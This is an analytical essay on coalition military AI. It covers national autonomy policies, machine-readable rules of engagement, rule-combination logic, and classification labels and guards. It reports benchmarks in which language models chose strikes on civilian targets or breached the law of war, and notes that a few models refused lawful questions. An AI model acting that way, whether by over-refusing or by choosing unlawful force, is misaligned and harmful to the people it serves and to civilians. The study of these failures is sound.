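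Britain's main policy, Joint Service Publication 936, dates from November 2024. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, sums up the policy's standard as "appropriate human oversight". According to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*, the British government says that it has no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon, and that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". An intention is easier to change than a prohibition, and Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that in June 2026 British officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. A minister has since repeated the "human involvement" wording in a parliamentary answer, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous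 weapons development*.

In 2021 the defence ethics committee that advises France's armed forces minister recommended that the country renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning those that could change their own rules for engaging targets without a human commander assessing the situation. The committee accepted weapons that identify and engage targets by themselves within limits of time, place and target type that a commander has set, possibly hours before the weapon fires.

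The three states therefore differ most clearly on what they rule out. The American directive excludes no category of weapon, Britain states only what it does not intend to do, and the French committee would renounce a class of weapons. For the weapons that all three might bring to a coalition, an officer could apply any of the general formulas to the same drone and conclude either that a human must choose the individual target or that a human may approve a type of target in advance.

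The policies also differ in scope, which matters more for the cable. The American directive covers weapon systems, whereas the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936* (2024) describes itself as the main framework for all AI in the department. *JSP 936* would cover a British agent that only reports a dragging anchor, but the directive might not cover an American one because it fires nothing, even though its report could lead a patrol ship to disable the vessel. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon extended to the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, which would narrow this gap.

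Practice can also come to differ from policy. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is small and some projects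 were at an early stage, but the answers are a reason to record what a particular system can do and when someone last tested its stop procedure, instead of copying the national policy into the record.

### Authority profiles and the AUKUS trials

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, has proposed a standard way to do this. His essay, Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), is about extended deterrence, a state's promise to defend its allies so that nobody attacks them. Oktenli's worry is that an ally's machine could open fire before anyone has consulted Washington, leaving the United States with an escalation it never chose. He makes three proposals:

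- Each state would publish an authority profile setting out which kinds of engagement its systems may carry out, what triggers human review and how to recall a pending action.
- Combined forces would adopt a common, tested procedure for stopping any coalition system, whatever its flag.
- Allies would add an annex on autonomy to their existing consultation arrangements, settling in advance how they would report and review an engagement by a machine and, where necessary, walk it back.

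Profiles would fill in the register's weakest fields. In an invented example for the cable, C's profile might allow its agent to track a ship and warn it by radio, require the captain's approval to block the ship's path, and let only the naval headquarters authorise disabling it. The orchestrator could then identify which responses are available immediately.

The common stop procedure is harder to fit with national command. If B's officer can halt C's vehicle, B has a veto over C's forces, perhaps while they are defending themselves. States will probably accept this more readily than a power to start an action, since stopping usually does less harm. The profile should list the exceptions, such as a vehicle that becomes a hazard by stopping in a shipping lane. Consultation under the annex comes after the event, so it cannot undo a sinking, but it could help governments avoid a second one.

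Oktenli's main practical evidence comes from Maritime Big Play, a series of trials under AUKUS, the defence agreement between Australia, Britain and the United States. The Australian Department of Defence says that in October 2024 operators in the United States controlled uncrewed systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast. UK Defence Journal's *AUKUS navies step up autonomous warfare push in 2026* reports that during the exercise Talisman Sabre in July 2025, personnel in Australia operated an extra-large underwater vehicle in Britain. GovCon Exec adds that they then transferred control of its mission back to Britain. Japan joined the trials that month and worked with the three navies to send tasks to an underwater vehicle by sound.

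These were real vehicles under remote control, which is stronger evidence than a staged software demonstration. But the published accounts describe only the connection. They don't explain whose rules applied while an Australian operator controlled a British vehicle, or whether a British officer could have overridden the operator. For such cases, a register would need an extra field for the state in control at that moment, alongside the owner.

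The navies' plans for 2026 include shared command software, a common baseline for autonomy and a joint test environment, according to Naval Today's *AUKUS partners to turbocharge development of robotic, autonomous systems in 2026* (2026). Oktenli considers the software and the baseline necessary but insufficient, because neither would give commanders a readable statement of each ally's engagement rules. His essay contains no completed profile, and no state has publicly tried one. It is uncertain whether governments would fill one in honestly, because many kept their caveats in Afghanistan unofficial.

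### Whether profiles help an adversary

One objection to publishing the profiles is that adversaries could exploit them. If C announces that its boats never block a ship more than 2 kilometres from the cable (an invented threshold), a hostile captain will stay 3 kilometres away. If A's boats act at 5 kilometres, the captain will choose the stretch that C patrols. Oktenli warns that visibly different national rules would give adversaries "a map of where the alliance hesitates", which is in tension with his call to publish them.

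Oktenli's essay also provides grounds for a reply. An adversary can work out the rules by staging provocations and watching which systems respond. He expects China and Russia to do this because both already use pressure short of armed conflict. On this view, secrecy gives little protection but causes daily problems for allies who don't know one another's rules.

The strength of the reply depends on how many provocations the adversary needs. Suppose C's boats respond at some fixed distance between 0 and 16 kilometres. An adversary can find that distance to within a kilometre in four approaches by halving the range of possible distances each time. If the distance also depends on five yes-or-no conditions, such as darkness or the ship's flag, there are 32 combinations, and learning all of them separately takes 128 approaches. (The distances and conditions are invented, and the counts are right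 only if the boats always respond in the same way.) Software that follows fixed rules is easier to map than a human captain, who may be tired or have just received new orders. But an adversary who sees no response can't be sure whether C's rules forbade one or C's duty officer was slow to answer.

Probing also becomes more dangerous as the response gets more severe. An adversary risks little by testing when C will send a radio warning, but it has to risk losing a ship to learn when C will disable one. The reply is therefore convincing for warnings and shadowing, which adversaries will learn about anyway, but much weaker for the use of force, where publication would give them information that is dangerous to get by other means.

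Sharing full profiles only among allies avoids most of this drawback and still serves Oktenli's main purpose, because allied commanders are the ones who need to rely on the rules. The public could still learn that a stop procedure exists and which decisions a state always reserves for a human. Thresholds would stay in the classified register, and fewer states could see the most sensitive entries.

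One weakness of this is that allies leak. American officials publicly accused France of passing word of planned arrests to the Serbs during NATO's hunt for war criminals in Bosnia. According to the chapter *NATO at War*, the French government denied that this was its policy but did not deny that officers had done it. Secrecy can also leave allied officers better informed than a state's own parliament, which a government may find hard to defend. Shared profiles would still differ, so an adversary could notice that A's boats respond sooner than C's. The coalition could reduce that difference by agreeing on the same response for warnings and shadowing, where national laws are least likely to conflict, and by varying which state's boats patrol each stretch of the cable.

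## Turning rules of engagement into checks that software can run

The register gives the orchestrator the name of the person to ask about C's patrol ship. To avoid asking about everything, the orchestrator also needs the rules of engagement in a form that software can apply. NATO Allied Command Transformation plans to feed rules of engagement, the commander's intent and legal thresholds into its Next Generation Targeting system, but its announcement gives no method for turning a legal threshold into something a program can test.

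### From a written rule to a check

Suppose the coalition had this rule for the cable: "Inside the guard zone, a coalition ship may board a merchant ship if there is strong reason to suspect that it is damaging the cable and boarding is necessary to stop the damage. It must hail the ship first." A programmer and a military lawyer would split the rule into separate conditions and ask what could show whether each one is met.

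| Condition (all invented) | Who or what settles it | If there is no answer |
|---|---|---|
| The ship is inside the guard zone | Its position, compared with the zone's coordinates | Ask the watch officer |
| It is a merchant ship | A shipping register | Ask the watch officer |
| The patrol ship has hailed it | The radio log | Condition not met |
| Any consent the acting state requires is on file | A signed entry from the person the state has named | Condition not met |
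| There is strong reason to suspect it | The patrol ship's captain | Condition not met |
| Boarding is necessary | The patrol ship's captain | Condition not met |

Software can check position, ship type, the radio log and consent against records, although errors in those records can make the check wrong. It can't check suspicion and necessity this way, because they depend on what the other ship's crew intends and what would happen if the patrol ship took milder action. Software can help by showing the captain the other ship's course, speed and failure to reply, but the captain should decide whether each condition is met. The system should store that decision with the captain's name, the time and the evidence on the screen at that moment.

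Replacing such a judgement with a number can change what the rule permits. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes a self-defence rule taken from US Marine Corps training material. The rule lets a unit use more force than its attacker did, in means and intensity, but the nature, duration and scope of the force should not exceed what the situation requires. A programmer might encode this as "use no heavier weapon than the attacker". That is easy to check, but it would forbid greater force even when the rule allows it.

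Numerical limits work better for deciding who makes a judgement than for making the judgement itself. Where a state has capped the civilian harm its representative may approve, software can compare the estimated harm with the cap and refer any strike with a higher estimate to that state's capital. A human still has to decide whether the harm is proportionate, meaning not excessive in relation to the military advantage.

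### Permissions, prohibitions and obligations

The invented rule contains a permission ("may board") and an obligation ("must hail"). A caveat usually adds a prohibition. Software must handle the three differently. A captain who never uses a permission breaks no rule, and a permission from the coalition does not cancel a prohibition from the captain's own state. Obligations are the easiest to overlook. A program that only examines proposed actions will flag a forbidden boarding, but it won't detect a failure to rescue a drowning sailor, because there is no proposed action to examine. Each obligation therefore needs a deadline, an owner and a separate monitor.

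Rules can also conflict. If C's patrol ship must stay in the guard zone and must also rescue people in danger at sea, it cannot obey both rules when a sailor is in the water just outside the zone. C's register entry resolves this conflict by listing rescue as an exception. Without such an entry, the software should report the conflict instead of applying whichever rule it read first.

Gaps cause subtler trouble. Many rule languages use "negation as failure", which treats a statement as false when the program cannot derive it. Consider two lines that programmers in different states might write:

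`allowed(board) :- not forbidden(board).`

`forbidden(board) :- not allowed(board).`

The first allows boarding unless some rule forbids it, and the second forbids boarding unless some rule allows it. Either works as a default, but if the orchestrator loads both and has no other rule about boarding, the program has two equally valid solutions, one that allows boarding and one that forbids it. So the states have to agree on what a missing rule means before they connect anything. For the cable I would use the register's default, "ask", and treat an unanswered question as no consent.

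Bertino, Russo and colleagues, in *Generative Policies for Coalition Systems*, list four properties to check in any set of machine-readable rules. The set should be consistent (no two rules contradict each other), complete (every action that needs a rule has one), and free of both irrelevant and redundant rules. They point out that whether two rules conflict may depend on the context, so rules that are consistent in harbour can still conflict at sea.

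### Combining the rules of several states

Each state's national agent could answer a question about a proposed action with "no", "ask" or "yes", which the orchestrator stores as 0, 1 and 2. The states would not have to disclose the rules behind the answers. For an action *a*, the orchestrator takes the lowest relevant answer:

$$d(a) = \min\{r_{\text{coalition}}(a),\ r_{\text{acting state}}(a),\ r_{\text{suppliers}}(a)\}$$

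The acting state is the one whose unit would carry out the action, and its rules always bind that unit. The suppliers are the states whose information the decision relies on, and each answers only whether the coalition may use its information for this purpose. If several parties answer "ask", all of them must approve.

The table applies this to the cargo ship, using invented rules. A flag state is the country where a ship is registered.

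| Action | A's rules | B's rules | C's rules | Result for C's patrol ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed inside the guard zone | Allowed inside the guard zone |
| Hail | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Board | Allowed on strong suspicion | Only with the flag state's consent | Only with the consent of C's minister | Ask the captain (coalition rule) and C's minister |

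The result depends on which ship is nearest. If it were A's ship, the captain could decide alone, but the captain of B's ship would have to wait for the flag state, which may be slow to answer and has no duty to keep to the coalition's timetable.

The orchestrator could easily make either of two mistakes. It might treat A's permission as permission for the whole coalition and send C's ship to board. Or it might apply every state's rules to every ship and demand the flag state's consent for a boarding by C, although only B requires it. The second mistake looks cautious, but it would add a condition that no law or order imposes on C's ship, and the cable might break while the coalition waits for consent. If B's sailors aboard C's ship took part in the boarding, however, B's rules would presumably bind them too.

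The table also shows that C's register entry conflicts with its rule on boarding. The entry names the duty officer at naval headquarters as the person who can consent, but the rule requires the minister's consent. Software that read only the register would accept the duty officer's answer. A consistency check should catch this before the operation, and C would then correct the entry so that the duty officer forwards boarding requests to the minister.

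Suppose also that B allows partners to use its report to hail the cargo ship with a warning, but not to justify boarding it (an invented caveat). The orchestrator can easily leave out B's report and check whether the other evidence is enough to justify boarding. But a captain who has read the report cannot forget it, so the captain's suspicion may rest partly on information that B has ruled out for this purpose. One remedy is to ask for the captain's assessment before showing the captain B's report. Another is to ask a second officer who has not seen it.

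### Learning rules from past decisions

Writing all these rules by hand takes skilled people a long time, and the rules change during an operation. The US Army Research Laboratory and Britain's Ministry of Defence funded research on an alternative, called "generative policy", through the Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences (DAIS) programme. Under this approach, a state gives a device a general specification, and the device generates detailed rules for its own circumstances.

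The main tool was the answer set grammar, which has two layers. The first is an ordinary grammar that defines which sentences count as rules, for example "a ship may [action] if [condition]". On its own, it would also accept a rule allowing a ship to board on Tuesdays. The second layer is a set of logical constraints that removes rules that make no sense or are unacceptable in the current context.

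The software learns the constraints while the grammar stays fixed. Each training example pairs a rule with a context and is marked acceptable or unacceptable. The software searches a set of candidate constraints for a combination that admits every acceptable example and excludes every unacceptable one. A lawyer can read and inspect the result, which is an advantage over a neural network. But several combinations may fit the same examples, and the software cannot determine which one the state intended.

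Bertino and colleagues met this problem when they tried to learn access-control rules, which determine who may open which file, from a public set of requests and decisions. Their software recovered some of the original rules but got others wrong. One wrong rule depended on the ages of the user and the file. Another did not properly specify whom it applied to. A third treated "not applicable", the response when no rule covers a request, as a decision. They also warn that if a few database administrators hold a permission, the software may generalise carelessly and grant it to all of them.

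The military applications used constructed examples. In *Using an ASG based Generative Policy to Model Human Rules*, White, Ingham and colleagues (2019) wrote rules for convoys resupplying coalition troops in a city and generated decisions from them. The software then recovered the rules from those decisions. In *Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models*, Cunnington, White and de Mel (2019) explain that suitable military data are not publicly available. They built a generator that combines weather, terrain and mission type into up to 125,000 missions and labels each partner's request to borrow equipment "approve" or "reject" using a formula the user sets. Success on such data shows that the method can find a rule when one exists and is applied without exception. Real officers are less consistent and don't log all their reasons.

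DAIS ITA's *Answer Set Grammar for Efficient Generation of Policies in Coalition Environments* reports that its system, learning from few examples, was more accurate than existing machine-learning classifiers on autonomous-vehicle and convoy-resupply tasks, but gives no figure. It places the system at technology readiness level 4 on the usual nine-level scale, meaning the researchers had validated it only in the laboratory.

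An experiment with camera images suggests that the facts may be harder to get right than the rules. *Towards a Coalition Focused Neural-Symbolic Generative Policy Model* (Cunnington, Russo and colleagues, 2019) used images from London traffic cameras, with red buses standing in for enemy vehicles. Under rules written by people, a convoy that saw an enemy vehicle would send ground troops if they were available and take another route if they were not. It would also take another route if the image was unclear, and otherwise carry on. After training on 10,000 examples, the system beat a plain neural network on 500 test cases, but its accuracy was still "far below acceptable levels" for real use. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when handwritten digits, which are much easier to recognise, replaced the traffic images. Image recognition has improved so much since 2019 that the low score is out of date,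 but a correct rule will still give a wrong answer whenever the system misreads the scene.

A later DAIS tool, FastLAS, can run on a small device without a link to headquarters. DAIS ITA's *Policy Generation for Edge Devices in Coalitions* describes a demonstration in which devices entered an unfamiliar setting and learned how to behave from other devices nearby. The software is open source, and its makers say it would need hardening for operational use. A more basic problem for rules of engagement is that C's agent would learn A's rules if it learned from A's boats.

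Past decisions are also a poor source of authority. If C's minister has approved every boarding request so far, a system trained on those decisions may learn a rule that C allows boarding, even though the written rule requires the minister's approval. I think learned rules are more useful for comparison with the written ones. Where they differ, either the written rule is out of date or officers have stopped following it, and the state would want to know which.

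### What a fixed rule engine costs

A conventional rule engine approves or rejects what an agent proposes, much as KAoS did in CoAX. In *Safe and Policy-Compliant Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI*, Pasupuleti, Allala and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed rule engine that does only this with their own system, CAMCO. They simulated three commercial tasks: approving payments, adjusting payroll and releasing cloud software. They ran each method through 500 episodes of each task.

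CAMCO treats the agents' joint choice as an optimisation problem, maximising total benefit while meeting every rule and keeping total risk below a limit. When an agent proposes a forbidden action, CAMCO replaces it with the nearest allowed one. If the combined risk is still too high, it increases the penalty for risk and has the agents propose again. If a fixed number of rounds doesn't produce an acceptable result, it switches to a safe setting or refers the decision to a human.

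| Task | Violations with no rules enforced | Deadlocks, rule engine | Deadlocks, CAMCO | Utility, rule engine | Utility, CAMCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 23.4% | 12.8% | 1.2% | 71.3% | 96.8% |
| Payroll | 18.6% | 8.4% | 0.8% | 74.6% | 94.2% |
| Cloud software | 31.2% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 65.8% | 92.1% |

A deadlock is an episode in which the agents never reach an allowed joint action. Utility is the benefit they achieve, as a share of the most they could get by ignoring the rules. Neither the rule engine nor CAMCO had any violations, because the same encoded rules filter the actions and count the violations. The count would have been zero even if a programmer had encoded a rule wrongly.

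The comparison is most useful for suggesting that an engine should list permitted alternatives when it rejects an action, so that the coalition isn't left with nothing to do. If it rejects boarding but lists shadowing and hailing as permitted, the operation can continue. The percentages shouldn't be applied to the cable case, because the scenarios are commercial and one company's payroll agents don't keep secret rules from one another.

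Two of CAMCO's assumptions also fit a coalition badly. The proof that it will reach an acceptable result assumes that every agent has a default action with no risk. A payment can wait until tomorrow, but waiting near the cable is risky because the anchor keeps moving. CAMCO also needs a measure of which allowed action is "nearest" to the forbidden one. If boarding is forbidden, the nearest allowed action might be blocking the cargo ship's path, which could cause a collision. A human should probably list the substitutes in advance.

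### Language models as interpreters of the rules

Language models could shorten the work, because they can read a rule in prose and apply it to a situation nobody foresaw. Three recent tests indicate how well they do this, but the scores differ widely because the tests measure different things.

Johns and colleagues asked 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three options. The models were better at identifying facts and stated limits than at weighing competing values or judging proportionality under uncertainty. A few models refused lawful questions, apparently because of words such as "engage", but none refused more than 1.7% of them.

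The multiple-choice format makes these scores overstate how well the models would do in practice. One question describes an attack likely to cause 15 civilian casualties. The wrong answers are that any civilian casualty makes the attack unlawful and that no restriction applies. The right answer is that the harm must not be excessive and that the unit must take precautions. A model can choose the right answer without deciding whether 15 casualties would be excessive, which a commander would have to decide.

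*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models by having them write their own plans for 136 situations based on conflicts since 1945. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law of war in 92.0% of cases, and the worst, a small version of Llama, in 31.0%. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38%, followed by attacks on protected sites, at 27%. Models that mentioned the relevant legal limits more often also broke them less. Letting a model reason before answering improved compliance by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points.

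The weak results for small models matter at sea, where a patrol ship with a poor connection may have to run one on board. Compressing the small Llama model to save memory cut its compliance from 31.0% to 7.5%. The scores may not be fully reliable, though, because the three language models that graded the plans were also among the models tested.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested models in simulated crises of 14 turns. In each turn, six states, all run by the same model, each chose up to three actions from a list that included strikes on hospitals and refugee camps. Across 90 simulated crises, the states struck at least one civilian target in 16.7% of those run with Gemini 2.5, about a third with GPT-4o and 66.7% with Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per crisis, about 1.4% of the maximum of 252 actions. A small error rate per decision can therefore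 make a violation likely over a whole crisis.

The models Drinkall tested are now old, and even those in WARBENCH date from the beginning of 2026, so current ones would probably do better. But the three tests are indirect evidence of how well a model would do the job an orchestrator would give it. None of them requires a model to apply several states' rules to one ship, and they mostly concern war, while the cable example takes place in peacetime.

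The most useful result for encoding rules comes from a side experiment in *WARBENCH*, in which five models judged whether plans in 27 scenarios were lawful, first with checklists written by military lawyers and then without them. The models agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time with the checklists and 71.1% without. They also wrongly judged 6.2% of lawful decisions unlawful with the checklists and 20.0% without. The sample is small, but the gap supports having lawyers break down the rule and a model apply the parts. However, the lawyers had time to do this carefully. Preparing each scenario in the full benchmark took three to five hours, so the coalition would have to write its checklists long before a ship approached the cable.

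### Whether the software should block or warn

One argument for blocking is that the coalition commander has no authority to waive C's ban on boarding without its minister's consent. If the software only warns, an officer at coalition headquarters can dismiss the warning and send C's captain an order that C has forbidden. The captain can still refuse, but only after losing time and perhaps under pressure from allies. Blocking also suits rare, clear errors of the kind Drinkall found. His simulation labelled every target, so a simple filter could have stopped every strike on a hospital, but real buildings and ships don't come with reliable labels.

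Blocking an action, however, makes the programmer's reading of a rule final. The rule may be out of date, as some German caveats were in 2009, or it may lack an exception that every lawyer takes for granted. Self-defence is the most serious case, because a program that held back a captain's response to an attack could lead to deaths. Johns and colleagues recommend a separate checker that flags doubtful outputs and passes them to a human. CADET, an older planning tool for coalitions, did something similar. When a plan demanded more resources than were available, it marked the activity as "questionable", carried on planning and left the correction to the user (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016, *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*). But a shortage of helicopters is easier to fix later than an unlawful boarding, so this precedent supports warnings during planning more than during execution.

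False alarms are a problem whether a checker blocks actions or warns officers about them. If it flagged one lawful action in five as unlawful, as the models without checklists did, blocking would stop too many proper tasks, and officers would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

I would let the software block a task only when a recorded fact, such as missing consent, shows that the acting state forbids it. Only that state's named official should be able to lift the block. The software should only warn about suspicion, necessity and proportionality, and about anything a language model has inferred. It should never restrain a captain acting in self-defence. In the cable example, the orchestrator would hold back the boarding order and forward the request to C's minister. While the minister decides, the coalition commander could order C's patrol ship to shadow and hail the cargo ship, which every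 state's rules already allow.

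## Passing information between classification regimes

C's minister and captain both need an explanation of why the coalition suspects the cargo ship. The minister is deciding whether to allow the boarding, and the captain must judge under the coalition's rule whether the suspicion is strong. The best evidence is in A's report, which A releases to B but not to C.

Armed forces have traditionally kept networks of different secrecy levels physically apart and had a person review each item before it crosses, according to Norway's defence research establishment (FFI, 2013). That person could not keep up with an orchestrator that exchanges messages with three national agents every few seconds. Automating the check requires a label that software can read and a device that acts on it.

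### Labels and guards

A NATO standard called STANAG 4774 sets the format of the label. Isode (2026), a company that sells military messaging software, prints an example that follows the rules of a multinational trial in June 2025. Without its markup, the label contains five fields:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | CWIX25 | Names the rule book that defines the other fields |
| Classification | SECRET | Gives the secrecy level |
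| Releasable to | AUS | Lists the states that may read the data, here only Australia |
| Created | 18 April 2025 | Dates the label |
| Review | 18 April 2034 | Says when someone should reconsider it |

The policy field is necessary because states define their classification levels differently. The United States, for example, has no RESTRICTED level of its own. Software at a boundary may therefore have to translate a label from one policy to another, and a wrong translation changes who can read the document.

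A second standard, STANAG 4778, covers how the label is attached to the data. The basic version only associates the two, while a stronger version adds a digital signature so that the receiver can detect a changed report or a swapped label and can usually identify the originator. The standard also allows different labels on different parts of a document. State A could mark the sentence "the cargo ship is slowing" for all three states and restrict the next sentence, about the sensor that detected this, to itself and State B. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) gives the purpose as consistent binding across organisations, so that partners can trust one another's labels.

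A guard between two networks checks that each message has a label, that any signature is valid and that the receiving network may hold data with that label. It blocks any message that fails a check. FFI (2012) built a prototype that used draft versions of both standards. Isode says that NATO is now moving to make the labels mandatory, although several of Isode's own products were still due to gain support for them during 2026.

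A guard can either test each label against the receiver's clearance, which records the levels and release lists the receiver qualifies for, or accept only labels that exactly match an entry on an approved list. Isode's guard uses exact matching, which is simpler and easy to verify but rigid. If the approved list for C's network contains only "SECRET, releasable to A, B and C", the guard will block a report marked for A, B, C and D, even though C is entitled to read it. Three states can form only seven release lists, but NATO's 32 members could form more than four billion, so a coalition using exact matching has to agree on a few standard ones.

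A guard of this kind does not check whether the label is right. Kongsgård, Nordbotten and colleagues (2017), in *Data Leakage Prevention for Secure Cross-Domain Information Exchange*, think guards can be built with high assurance, but even a perfect guard will release a secret that someone has mislabelled RESTRICTED. That may be why *Information sharing across security domains*, also from FFI, recommends keeping networks isolated unless there is a strong need to connect them. It recommends a one-way device called a diode if information only has to flow up to the more secret network. The cable needs a guard because C's reports have to go up and a warning has to come down.

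### The combination rule

When the orchestrator combines several reports, the product needs a label of its own. The cautious rule gives it the highest secrecy level among the inputs and releases it only to states that appear on every input's list. For a product *P* made from reports *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

$$\text{level}(P) = \max_i\ \text{level}(x_i) \qquad \text{release}(P) = \bigcap_i\ \text{release}(x_i)$$

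Applied to the cable, with invented labels, the rule gives this:

| Information | Secrecy level | Releasable to |
|---|---|---|
| A's report | SECRET | A, B |
| B's report | SECRET | A, B, C |
| C's report | RESTRICTED | A, B, C |
| Product of all three | SECRET | A, B |
| Product of B's and C's reports only | SECRET | A, B, C |

C supplied one of the reports and owns the only ship near enough to act, but the ship's captain is not allowed to read the conclusion. C is not on A's release list, so its clearances make no difference. If the patrol ship has only a RESTRICTED terminal (another invented detail), the secrecy level also prevents the captain from receiving even the product that leaves out A's report.

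Under this rule, fewer people can read the orchestrator's products as it improves and combines more sources. Suppose each report has a 90% chance of being releasable to C, independently of the others. A product of two reports then has an 81% chance of being releasable to C, and a product of ten has a 35% chance. The orchestrator can reach more readers by making a separate product for each audience, but then A and B work from a different picture than C does, and an officer of B who notices the difference is not allowed to explain it to C.

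Programmers also have to decide what to do when no state appears on every release list. Isode's sample labels include one that reads SECRET and has no release list. Depending on the policy, a missing list may mean that anyone with a SECRET clearance can read the document. Software that computes an empty list and then leaves out the field could open the most restricted product to everyone with that clearance, so it should stop and report an error instead.

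### Ways to inform C

Under originator control, B needs A's consent to pass A's information to C, even if B summarizes it in its own words. Every remedy therefore depends on a decision by A, which A can make during the incident or beforehand.

| Remedy | What C's captain receives | What A has to do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced version | A warning that omits the source and method | Write or approve the wording | It may be too thin to support a judgement |
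| Originator's consent | The full report | Find the official who can release it | It may take too long, and A cannot take the report back |
| Computing inside A's network | Only an answer, such as "yes, dragging" | Run the analysis and approve release of the answer | C can't check the answer |
| Trusted officers from C | Advice from a compatriot who has read the report | Clear the officers in advance and admit them to its network | The officer may not explain the advice |

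A reduced version is quickest to send if A has approved the wording before the incident. A might agree that the orchestrator can send "An ally has reliable evidence that this ship is dragging its anchor" whenever A's agent reports high confidence. But the captain must then decide how much weight to give an anonymous ally's word. That may be enough to justify hailing the ship, but before boarding it, the captain may want to know whether the evidence is a sonar recording or a guess from the ship's speed.

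Asking for consent gives the captain the most information, but the request has to be answered within the same 30 minutes (an invented figure) as the request to C's minister, so the orchestrator should send both at once. A's entry in the coalition's register of authority would need to list the official who can release information and how long that person usually takes to answer.

If A runs the analysis, B and C send their reports into A's network, and A shares only the conclusion. This uses all the evidence without directly exposing any of it. However, A then decides a question on which C's sailors may risk their lives, and C cannot check A's reasoning for errors.

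A trusted officer from C who works inside A's network can partly correct that by reading the evidence, questioning A's analysts and telling the captain, "I have seen it, and I would act on it." The captain probably has more confidence in a compatriot than in an ally's software. But A has to clear the officer long before the ship appears, C has to keep someone on duty at night, and C's minister may not accept a recommendation the officer can't explain.

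For the cable, the most practical arrangement is probably for the orchestrator to send a warning with pre-approved wording at once, with a cleared officer who can vouch for it. The captain can shadow and hail the ship while the request for full release is processed.

When states find no such arrangement, the one that holds the secret may plan alone. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, the United States put some sorties, including those of its stealth aircraft, on a separate tasking order, which kept the details of the aircraft and their missions from its allies. Under such a split, allied planners and air controllers have to work around flights they may know nothing about. Planning alone also works only for a state that can act with its own forces, and A has no ship within reach of the cable.

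### What a yes-or-no answer reveals

Releasing only a yes-or-no answer looks safe because it carries little information. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) use labels that rank outputs by how much information they can carry: a yes-or-no value carries the least, a choice from a fixed list somewhat more, and free text has no limit. A policy can then allow a yes-or-no answer to leave a context but block free text.

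Even one answer can reveal a lot to a partner that already has some of the underlying information. C has read its own report and B's. If neither mentions an anchor and the combined answer is "yes", C can conclude that A has a source that detected one. The timing of the answer may also indicate the type of source. An answer two minutes after the anchor drops suggests a nearby sensor, while one an hour later suggests a satellite.

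Repeated answers reveal much more, because C can narrow down A's secrets by halving, just as an adversary could find the distance at which C's boats respond. Suppose A has a secret seabed sensor whose coverage runs out from the shore and ends somewhere along a 64-kilometre stretch of the cable. By having a boat drag an anchor at chosen points and asking A's agent whether it detects anything, C could locate the edge to within a kilometre in six questions. (The sensor and distances are invented, and the count assumes that the sensor never misses.)

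A can make this harder by answering only about real incidents, limiting the number of questions and sending replies at fixed intervals. It could also reply "no warning" whether it has no evidence or declines to share what it has, but C's captain could then no longer treat that reply as a sign that the cable is safe.

Actions leak information as well. If the coalition suddenly orders C's ship to hail one cargo ship out of twenty, C learns that someone has evidence against that ship. In *SPA* (2026), a design for AI agents that keep their memory between requests, a step that the agent takes only because of secret data inherits the restrictions on that data. Under this rule, the order to C's captain in the cable example would be SECRET for A and B, and nobody could send it. Costa and colleagues accept the leak. Their system controls where the content of secret data goes but not what an observer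 could infer from the agent's choice of actions, because preventing such inferences would rule out almost any visible action after the agent has read a secret. A coalition also has to accept some of the leak, though A can limit it with a caveat on how partners may use its report.

### What AI adds

A careful analyst labeling a document that draws on several sources knows which paragraph came from which report. A language model, however, processes all its inputs as one stream of text, and nothing in its summary reliably shows which input influenced which sentence. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), if software gives the whole output the labels of everything the model has processed, every item soon tends to carry every label, and the labels no longer help anyone decide what to share.

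The combination rule can also set the level too low. One RESTRICTED report of where C's patrol ship refuelled is harmless, but fifty may reveal the ship's schedule and the nights when nobody guards the cable, and the rule would still label the collection RESTRICTED. *TACTICS* (2015), a design for military networks, called detecting information that becomes sensitive in combination a substantial research challenge. An agent that can read thousands of reports in a minute makes such combinations much easier to find, both for the coalition and for a spy. The rule's level is therefore best treated as a minimum, and someone who knows what an enemy would look for should review large collections.

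An agent's memory prolongs the problem. If the orchestrator reads A's report on Monday and still has it in memory on Thursday, an unrelated message to C that day might contain a trace of it. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are even harder to handle. A model trained on classified reports may later reproduce passages from them, and the weights contain no separate paragraph for a guard to inspect. It is safer to treat the whole model as a product of its training data under the combination rule. B then could not give C a model that B had trained on even one of A's reports.

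Retrieval avoids part of this difficulty. The documents stay in an ordinary store, and the model receives the relevant ones only when someone asks a question, so software can check the user's clearance first. Allied Command Transformation's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such an assistant, NATO's AIDA. It works on NATO's classified network, draws on hundreds of thousands of files at different classification levels and cites its sources. The citations should make an answer easier to label, although the article does not explain how AIDA labels an answer that uses files at several levels.

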